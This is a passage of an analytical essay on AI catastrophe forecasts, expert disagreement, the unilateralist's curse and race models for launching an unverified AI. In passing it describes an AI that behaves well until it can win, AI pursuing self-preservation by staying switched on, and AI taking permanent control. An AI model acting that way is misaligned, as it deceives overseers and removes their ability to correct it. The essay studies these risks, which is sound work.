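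More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked about a narrower outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, adds the experts' forecasts when neither scenario is assumed, and similar forecasts obtained from four leading AI models in September.

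| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole century, which would make the break-even chance 90 percent. These forecasts are not directly comparable with the 2023 survey because they count a disaster that killed one person in eight as a catastrophe, but not an AI that took permanent control and left most people alive.

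The panel does expect serious accidents. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance.

### What the disagreement is about

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 replies. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. Respondents fell into two clusters, one viewing future AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly averaged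 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. In the whole sample, 63 percent knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Ignorance could explain the low estimates, but people who worry about a subject also tend to read more about it, and the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. With a 10 percent response rate, the survey can't show which explanation is right.

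Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects capable AI assistants to protect people from hostile AI, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure allows no second chance, and that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

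Yampolskiy's argument also shows why a p(doom) estimate needs to state the period it covers. Any constant annual risk adds up to near-certainty if it lasts long enough. At 1 percent a year, for example, the cumulative risk exceeds 99 percent after about 460 years. Near-certainty over such a long period would be a very poor reason to launch an unverified system this year.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

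The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by having people predict measurable outcomes by a fixed date, then waiting to see who was right. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a good way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He quotes the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a p(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

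Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Nobody has built an AI much more capable than people, so the base rate depends on which past events forecasters count as similar. Comparing AI to earlier technologies suggests a low rate, because none of them wiped out humanity. Comparing it to a more capable species suggests a higher one, because such species have often displaced less capable ones. The long history of failed doomsday predictions is only mildly reassuring, because people can look back on such predictions only if they failed.

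The default risk is even harder to check than p(doom), because if developers launch, nobody will learn what would have happened if they hadn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But he lists conditional forecasting, or predicting what will happen if something else does, as the first remaining challenge, and an estimate of default risk is a conditional forecast.

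The outcome an estimate refers to can also change as people repeat the number. Amodei's 2023 estimate was not specifically about extinction, but by 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute described an estimate of his as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades. The difference matters for the gamble because if an AI takeover has a 40 percent chance and would kill everyone in one case out of four, the risk of extinction is only 10 percent.

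Forecasters' track records do little to settle whether high or low estimates of long-term risk are right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

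Harford suggests that counting smaller AI disasters might reveal something about larger ones. Such a count would help test the view that danger will grow gradually, but it is a weaker test of Yudkowsky's view. He expects a dangerous system to behave well until it can win, so a decade without disasters would prove little. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions seem to apply only later, which makes his record impossible to assess.

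### Ten people who agree

Wide agreement on a forecast that nobody can score is much stronger evidence if the forecasters reached it independently. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that alignment is hopeless and consults ten analysts, each of whom is right three times out of four. If they work independently and all say it is hopeless, the odds that they are right are 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one. But if all ten adopted the same argument from the same essay, the odds are three to one, the same as if the reader had asked only one of them.

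Real forecasters usually fall between these extremes. If their errors are equally large on average, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts is as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten people are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and no number of additional people would bring the total to more than two.

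Kauk's study asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than that of the researchers surveyed. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably echo what people have written, including the published polls.

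Ten mathematicians who each check the same proof provide better evidence than one, even though they all learned it from the same source. But an outsider often can't tell who has checked an argument and who has just accepted it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample, for instance, had taken part in the same fellowship at Cambridge.

An exchange under Christiano's post shows how social pressure can affect what people say. One commenter said that many of Christiano's objections matched a list he had written privately after reading "AGI Ruin". Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. He thought the same fear explained why the tone of AI safety discussion changed so quickly after he became the first to say that everybody was dead. If so, some pessimists had reached their conclusions before he announced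 his, and their agreement is some evidence for his view, but outsiders can't distinguish them from people who were following him.

People with low estimates can share errors too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the following period superforecasters again underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that members of both groups have since adjusted, expecting AI to have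 a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that the superforecasters changed their minds more.

Given this record, a pessimist can reasonably discount low estimates of risk, but forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be. When the panel's experts assumed rapid progress, their median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 was still only 10 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent must also think the experts are badly wrong about what very capable AI would do.

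### Christiano on overconfidence

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about this last point, although he too believes powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's arguments are too weak to justify such confidence.

Christiano gives little weight to MIRI's failures, and he thinks Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is hard rests largely on them. For example, MIRI failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, but this does not persuade Christiano that corrigibility is unworkable. He also argues that Yudkowsky moves too easily from the failure of one technique to pessimism about a whole line of research, when future researchers could try other versions.

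Christiano also calls Yudkowsky overconfident about three of his premises. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect sudden leaps in AI's ability and to doubt that people could check its most important proposals. He considers it very unclear whether AI's methods of reasoning will be very alien, as Yudkowsky expects. He also cites two of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions that he considers mistaken, that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson and that advanced AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two mistakes chosen by a critic do not show how accurate Yudkowsky's predictions are overall, but Christiano also offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky thought would test his intuitions.

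Yudkowsky could reply that his case does not need every premise, since any one of several problems might be fatal. Christiano makes the similar point that people could survive in several ways, and only one has to work. If there were five independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five depended on the same unlikely condition, it could be as low as 10 percent. So someone who puts the default risk at 99 percent must think that almost every way of surviving has a negligible chance of working, or that they all fail for the same reason.

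### Whether surprises are mostly bad

Yudkowsky accepts that he is probably wrong about many things, but he expects most surprises about AI to make alignment harder. He argues that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, their prototype usually explodes sooner than they feared and for a reason they had not foreseen, rather than flying exactly where they wanted on half the expected fuel. He thinks that even a scheme that seemed to him certain to work in theory might have only a 50 percent chance of working in practice.

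There is some evidence that untried engineering can go worse than expected. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Christiano also says that a report by the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, describes at least ten technical difficulties as serious as those in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", and that only about half of them overlap with the ones Yudkowsky lists. If so, even a committed pessimist's long list of problems was incomplete. But the same forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, so untried engineering sometimes goes better than expected.

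The rocket comparison is most convincing when applied to a particular design, because many parts have to work and a mistake in any of them can ruin the whole. It is less convincing as support for an estimate that every approach will fail, because a mistake in the reasoning behind that estimate can mean the risk is lower. For example, if Yudkowsky is wrong about sudden leaps in ability, developers will have more time to learn from weaker systems.

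The comparison also applies to the gamble, since an unverified AI is an untried design. If developers believe that surprises are mostly bad and estimate their system's chance of success at 5 percent, they should lower that estimate unless they have already allowed for bad surprises.

### Between 1 percent and 99 percent

None of this evidence shows that the default risk is 1, 50 or 99 percent. One percent is close to the panel's median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, but well below the median researcher's answer in 2023 for extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. Putting the latter risk at 1 percent also requires confidence about a technology that has repeatedly surprised the forecasters. An estimate of 50 percent for a particular launch, even if chosen out of ignorance, implies that a system with a 51 percent chance of success is worth deploying if the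 choice is now or never.

An estimate of 99 percent is far above what most researchers give, though that does not make it wrong. Christiano expects no strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until such systems already pose a meaningful risk each year, so one would expect roughly the present level of disagreement whether or not the pessimists are right.

A reader who cannot decide between these figures can still work out how much confidence the gamble requires. Suppose the default risk is 99 percent if the pessimist's analysis is correct and 50 percent if it isn't. The 5 percent plan makes sense only if the overall default risk is above 95 percent, so the reader must be at least about 92 percent sure of the pessimist's analysis. If the risk is instead 1 percent when that analysis is wrong, the reader must be about 96 percent sure. Optimists need similar confidence, since someone undecided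 between 1 percent and 50 percent must be about 92 percent sure of the lower figure to put the overall risk below 5 percent. Surveys and forecasting records cannot give anyone that much confidence in either analysis, so it would have to come from the technical arguments, which specialists still dispute.

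## How the most extreme estimate comes to decide

A launch can happen before specialists settle that dispute. If several developers could each launch an unverified system, only one team has to be sure enough of the pessimist's analysis to go ahead. The team with the highest estimate of the launch's value therefore decides for everyone, which makes a harmful launch more likely even if every team is honest, careful and concerned only with the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

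### A bad idea and several well-meaning actors

In their model, *N* actors share the same goal, and any of them can carry out an initiative alone. Its true value, *V*, is the same whoever carries it out, but nobody knows what it is. Each actor estimates *V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose the initiative is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. One actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

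*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, an actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 29 percent with two actors, about 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten, although each actor is as careful as before. The average of ten estimates would be above zero less than once in a thousand times.

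Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The chance that someone acts depends on how bad the initiative is compared with the usual size of the errors. With ten actors, it falls to 21 percent at a *V* of −2 and to about 1 percent at −3, so the problem is worst for initiatives whose harm is hard to see.

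### Who would launch

An actor estimates the gamble's value as *s* − (1 − *d*), the chance of surviving with the launch minus the chance without it. An actor can get a positive estimate by overestimating the default risk, the launch's chance of success, or both.

Suppose the true default risk is 50 percent and a launch has a 30 percent chance of success, so launching would lower the chance of survival by 20 points. Ten teams estimate both numbers, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of about 14 points each. Each team's estimate of how launching changes the chance of survival then has a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the true change is one standard deviation below zero, as in the example above. The chance that at least one team will want to launch is again about 82 percent. On average, a team that wants to launch thinks the default risk is 65 percent and its own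 chance of success is 45 percent. Each figure is only about 15 points too high, so a team can want to launch without being far off on either one.

The selection mainly favors errors in whichever estimate people disagree about more. If the errors had a standard deviation of 18 points for the default risk and 9 for the chance of success, the average team that wanted to launch would overestimate the default risk by about 24 points and its own chance of success by only 6. Since estimates of AI risk vary so widely, the teams most willing to launch will probably be unusually pessimistic about the default. Only about one in twenty researchers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the risk above 70 percent, but if the views of ten developers' leaders were drawn independently from that survey, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one leader put it that high.

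Pessimism about a technology usually makes people cautious. The person who most fears a new drug does not release it, so the danger comes from optimists. In the gamble of deploying a risky AI, fear of AI becomes a reason to deploy, because it makes not deploying look worse.

This selection would not favor someone who is equally pessimistic about every AI system. If that person overestimates the default risk by 20 percentage points and underestimates the launch's chance of success by the same amount, the errors cancel. The people most likely to launch are those who are pessimistic about every AI except their own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model of an AI race, where expecting a worse catastrophe makes actors more willing to move first if they trust their own safety work more than their rival's.

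Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that resembles the gamble. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. But when war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and by their account this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, and so had been too pessimistic about the default.

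The model assumes that a launch has the same value whoever carries it out. This fits the gamble poorly, because each developer has a different system and one may be safer than the rest. A team with an unusually high opinion of its own system could be right, and other teams' reluctance to launch theirs would be only weak evidence against it. But the teams are all estimating much the same default risk, so a team can't explain an unusually high estimate of that risk by pointing to differences between systems.

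### Correcting for the curse

The table compares five rules for a group of four actors, with errors of the same size as before. A harmful initiative has a value of −1 and a good one +1.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead | Chance that a good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an estimate above 0 acts | 50% | over 99% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
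| Anyone with an estimate above 1 acts | 9% | 94% |
| The group acts if its average estimate is above 0 | 2% | 98% |
| The group acts if at least three members approve | 1% | 88% |

Averaging does very well on both counts, so actors have a reason to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But developers may not know who else could launch, and a company that describes a dangerous capability in detail might help rivals copy it. People can also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

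Actors who can't talk to one another can still be more cautious. An actor's decision matters only if nobody else acts, so each should estimate the initiative's value assuming everyone else has rejected it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the estimate an actor should require before going ahead when the true value also varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should act on any positive estimate. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

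If one unit is 20 percentage points of survival, as in the example of the ten teams, each of four teams should launch only if the launch seems to raise the chance of survival by at least 20 points. The 5 percent plan would always fail this test because it can add at most 5 points. Teams could accept a smaller margin if they made smaller errors, but to justify launching for a gain of 4 points, they would need to estimate the default risk far more precisely than anyone has shown they can.

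*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often forget how much the curse depends on naive actors. Suppose 15 scientists each form an impression of whether publishing a dangerous discovery would do good, and each impression has a 75 percent chance of being right. Publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding. If everyone with a favorable impression publishes, a discovery that would do harm has about a 99 percent chance of being published. A rational scientist would notice that the silence of 14 colleagues is strong evidence against publishing. But if they all kept quiet for that reason, their silence would no longer be evidence about whether publishing would do good.

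The solution is for each scientist with a favorable impression to publish only about 15 percent of the time in this case. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that when identical actors can't communicate, no single actor can improve on the best strategy they could all share, which may involve chance in this way. This strategy helps a great deal, but a harmful publication still goes ahead about 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent under a majority vote.

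These calculations treat everyone's judgment as equally good. A pessimist could fairly object that the other developers' refusal to launch is weak evidence if they have barely thought about the default risk. But people with poor judgment can also believe their judgment is better than other people's. An actor whose errors are twice as large as everyone else's is about twice as likely to approve an initiative with a value of −1 (31 percent compared with 16). So an actor who finds that no one else wants to go ahead has some reason to suspect that their own error is unusually large.

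The other remedy is to leave the decision to a group or an institution. Actors can keep their own opinions and still follow the group's decision, a principle Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, for instance, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the following February had agreed on safety guidelines. Actors who can't hold a vote can try to predict its result.

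The outcome of a vote depends on who gets to vote. Some people can't carry out an initiative because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. For example, a vote among developers able to launch a powerful AI would exclude everyone who had refused to build one because they thought it was too dangerous. The voters would probably be more confident than most experts in their own ability to control such a system.

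Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the lowest risk estimate then determines the outcome. If an agreement to halt AI development needs the consent of every capable developer, the least worried one can block it. After a developer that underestimates the risk blocks a halt, another that overestimates it could then launch in desperation.

### Errors that everyone shares

The formula assumes the actors make independent errors, but people who have read the same arguments about AI risk may make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one belief is wrong 36 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time. If the errors always occur together, both figures become 20 percent. Shared errors therefore make a mistaken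 launch less likely when either of two teams can launch alone, but more likely when both must approve.

Li and Hai (2026) prove a similar result for groups of any size in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The next table shows the same idea for ten actors and an initiative with a value of −1.

| Correlation between errors | Anyone with a positive estimate acts | The group acts if its average estimate is positive |
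|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 13% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

As the correlation rises, the ten actors behave more like one, so there are fewer chances for somebody to be unusually wrong. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If the same flawed argument leads everyone to overestimate the default risk, a meeting of all ten will probably confirm the mistake. Dietrich and List describe a similar limit on juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors usually see the same evidence, so their votes are not independent even if they never speak to one another.

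A shared mistake can also make a launch look less unilateral than it is. In the comments under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, one reader imagines a population where 90 percent of people get their opinion from the same guru. An action the guru favors then seems to have broad support, even if the other 10 percent reached the opposite view independently.

Replacing the human reviewers with AI models would not necessarily help. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Taking the majority answer from three runs of the same model was barely better than using a single run. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. At that level, the majority verdict of even an unlimited number of reviewers, each right 80 percent of the time, would be wrong about 14 percent of the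 time.

Shared evidence also affects who acts first. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) models people who gather evidence, some of it shared, until they are sure enough to decide. The first to decide is less accurate than a person picked at random. When the shared evidence is misleading, people whose private evidence contradicts it take longer to decide, so someone who has been misled tends to decide before them.

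### The case for acting alone

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepted the argument but doubted that it often matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he pointed out that existing institutions correct many individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs should often try ideas that most people think worthless, because society benefits from the few who succeed, even though most will fail.

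Armstrong made exceptions for extreme but unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thought future AI would fall under all three. People have little experience of such disasters, so they have to rely on theoretical models. These models give very different estimates, which makes the curse worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that a general rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress, because society already punishes dissent in many ways. Its historical examples are Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The post accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need special caution, but argues that the dangers there are well known and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

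Bostrom and his coauthors concede much of this, saying it is not at all clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) admits that following the advice might have required Galileo to stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun, and calls this embarrassing. It offers several explanations for the good record of people who acted alone. Successes may be more memorable than failures. People may have been so deferential in the past that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky with what amounted to one large bet on science. If past deference is the explanation and people are still too deferential, discouraging independent action could make matters worse.

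Acting alone also works well in science for a mathematical reason. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) studies people searching for something hidden in one of many boxes, each with a private clue. If each of ten searchers has a 16 percent chance of picking the right box, the chance that at least one finds it is 82 percent. The same formula explains why a harmful launch is likely, but here the effect is useful because one success is enough and the failures do little damage. Following the majority instead could only lower that chance, because the searchers would give up their separate guesses.

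The record of scientific mavericks is a poor guide to this gamble, a search in which the first wrong choice kills everyone. That record also can't include an act that ended humanity, since nobody would be left to write it down. Another of the post's heroes is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. He acted on his own judgment, but he is famous for declining to take a step that could have led to a nuclear response. His example supports letting one person stop an irreversible act more than it supports letting one person start one.

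### Few developers and irreversible stakes

Few developers will probably be able to attempt a pivotal act, at least at first, which weakens the curse. If launching has a value of −1, a single developer has a 16 percent chance of launching by mistake. If five others catch up, as Yudkowsky guesses, the chance that at least one of the six launches rises to about 65 percent, provided their errors are independent. A company also counts as more than one actor if several employees could each start the system without permission. It can reduce that number by requiring several people to approve a launch.

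Irreversibility makes mistakes worse because nobody can correct them. It also gives them more chances to happen, because a team can reconsider a decision to wait but can't undo a launch. If four teams made new, independent estimates every year, the chance that one would launch within three years would be 87 percent instead of 50. Real estimates change slowly, so the increase would be smaller, but a team that keeps returning to the question may eventually do so when it is unusually desperate. It could guard against this by agreeing to reconsider only when it has new evidence.

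Requiring a second approval also helps, but not everyone will think it worthwhile, because it blocks good projects as well as bad ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organizations in which either of two managers can approve a project with organizations in which both must. If each manager approves 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, the looser rule accepts 96 percent of the good projects and 36 percent of the bad. The stricter rule accepts 64 percent of the good and 4 percent of the bad. Both acceptance rates fall by 32 percentage points, so the stricter rule is better if the expected losses from bad projects are greater than the expected gains from good ones.

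For the gamble, a successful launch raises the chance of survival by *d* and a failed one lowers it by 1 − *d*. The looser rule is therefore better when *s* × *d* is greater than (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*), which simplifies to *s* > 1 − *d*, the original condition for launching. If a plan has a 5 percent chance of success, someone who puts the default risk at 99 percent would want one manager's approval to be enough, while someone who puts it at 50 percent would insist on both for the same plan. Developers who disagree about the default risk will therefore disagree about how many approvals a launch should need, and they are more likely to agree on a rule before any of them has a system ready to launch.

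## How other developers and governments respond to such a plan

If rivals learn that a company intends to deploy an unverified system once it is desperate enough, they may rush to deploy first, sabotage the project or refuse to join an agreement that relies on the company's restraint. These responses raise the default risk of catastrophe, even if the company never deploys the system. Amodei (2026) makes the broader point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, unlike a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

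Suppose the world has a 10 percent chance of surviving if nobody plans a gamble, and a company adopts the 5 percent plan as a last resort. Rivals find out and cut corners to get ahead, which lowers the chance of surviving without a launch to 4 percent. The company then correctly calculates that launching would raise the chance of survival from 4 percent to 5 percent. But adopting the plan has already lowered that chance by 6 percentage points, and the launch recovers only one of them. The break-even rule is still the right test on the day of the launch, but a company deciding whether to adopt the plan should compare 5 percent with 10 percent.

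### A race that fear does not slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states that could each launch an AGI. In the simplest version the winner takes everything. Launching costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability *π*, in which case the state that launched it gains a prize worth *V*. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are

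Launching first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A state prefers to launch first if the top line is larger. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. The state therefore launches if the prize is worth more than *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let *I* be 10, *π* 50 percent and *D* 100. Each state will launch for any prize above 20, although a launch has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 120. If the prize is 100, the state that launches first expects to lose 10 and the other expects to lose 50, so both would rather launch. The paper calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the top of this range to 1,020 but leaves the bottom at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore makes these states no more willing to launch, but it widens the range of prizes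 for which they will launch at an expected loss.

A worse catastrophe does make them launch sooner if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The smallest prize for which a state will launch is then

[*I* − *D*(*π*ₛ − *π*ᵣ)] / *π*ₛ

where *π*ₛ is the probability that its own system is safe and *π*ᵣ the probability that its rival's is. Suppose a state gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent. If a catastrophe would cost 50, the state launches for any prize above 10. If a catastrophe would cost 100, the state launches for no prize at all, just to stop its rival from launching. The paper calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and finds it in the reasons that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given for building powerful AI themselves.

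The paper calls this result a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism differs. The curse that Bostrom and his coauthors described comes from random errors, gets worse with more actors and mostly disappears if the actors average their estimates. In the race, two states are enough, and they launch too early even if they agree on every number. Sharing their estimates might correct each state's belief that it is safer than the other, since they can't both be right. But that would only bring the smallest acceptable prize back up to 20, and a launch is worth its risks only if the prize is at least 120.

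In this model, a limited AI disaster would cause the slowdown some people hope for only if it led to rules that change the payoffs. A disaster that only made states expect a higher *D* would not slow them down, and it would speed up states that trust themselves more than their rivals. One possible rule is to make developers put up a large deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to depend on the missing certificate because nobody could collect it after an extinction. Another is to share the prize. In the example, promising the second state about 45 percent of it would raise the smallest prize worth launching for from 20 to 220, which is the right level once both states' losses count.

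These results depend heavily on what happens if a state holds back. The model assumes that its rival will then launch an equally dangerous system, so holding back protects nobody. If the rival would instead launch only half the time, and otherwise nothing would happen to either state, holding back halves the expected loss, and the smallest prize worth launching for rises from 20 to 70. If the rival would never launch, that threshold rises to 120 and the suicide region disappears. A developer with a reputation for desperate gambles makes its rivals more willing to launch, by convincing them that somebody will launch even if they hold back.

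### When restraint is the best response

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states know this. A state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The leading state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. In the last case, the race would be so close that no state would have time for safety.

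Katzke and Futerman therefore think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by doing what the other does. In their example, one state has the following payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(The paper prints the 0 and the 2 in each other's places, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. The table here follows the paper's description.)

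If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is more than one in nine. States that would gain a great deal from mutual restraint therefore need neither much trust nor perfect inspections to justify holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work fairly well, because other countries can see very large data centers being built. They concede that inspections would be much harder if developers learned to train superintelligence on fewer chips or at many scattered sites.

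In another example, a state has good reason to race. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares mainly about national survival will go ahead. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if nobody learned anything new about AI safety.

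*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe has to be before states prefer restraint. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses may still win later, and its system is then safe. The model expresses the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results.

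| Conditions | Cost above which a state should pause if its rival pauses | Cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the benefit, little technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the preemption model, a greater fear of catastrophe either changed nothing or made things worse, but in this model it favors restraint because pausing can prevent a catastrophe. The risk is 15 percent if both states race and zero if both pause.

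Extreme pessimists would put the risk far above 15 percent. If it is 95 percent and the conditions in the first row hold, a state should pause if its rival does, however small the harm from a catastrophe. But it should pause alone only if that harm is above about 350. Pausing alone would hardly change the outcome, because the model makes a reckless rival so much faster that it would almost certainly win. People who expect racing to be deadly therefore have a great deal to gain from a mutual halt but very little from stopping alone, which may be why a launch tempts some people who have given up on a halt.

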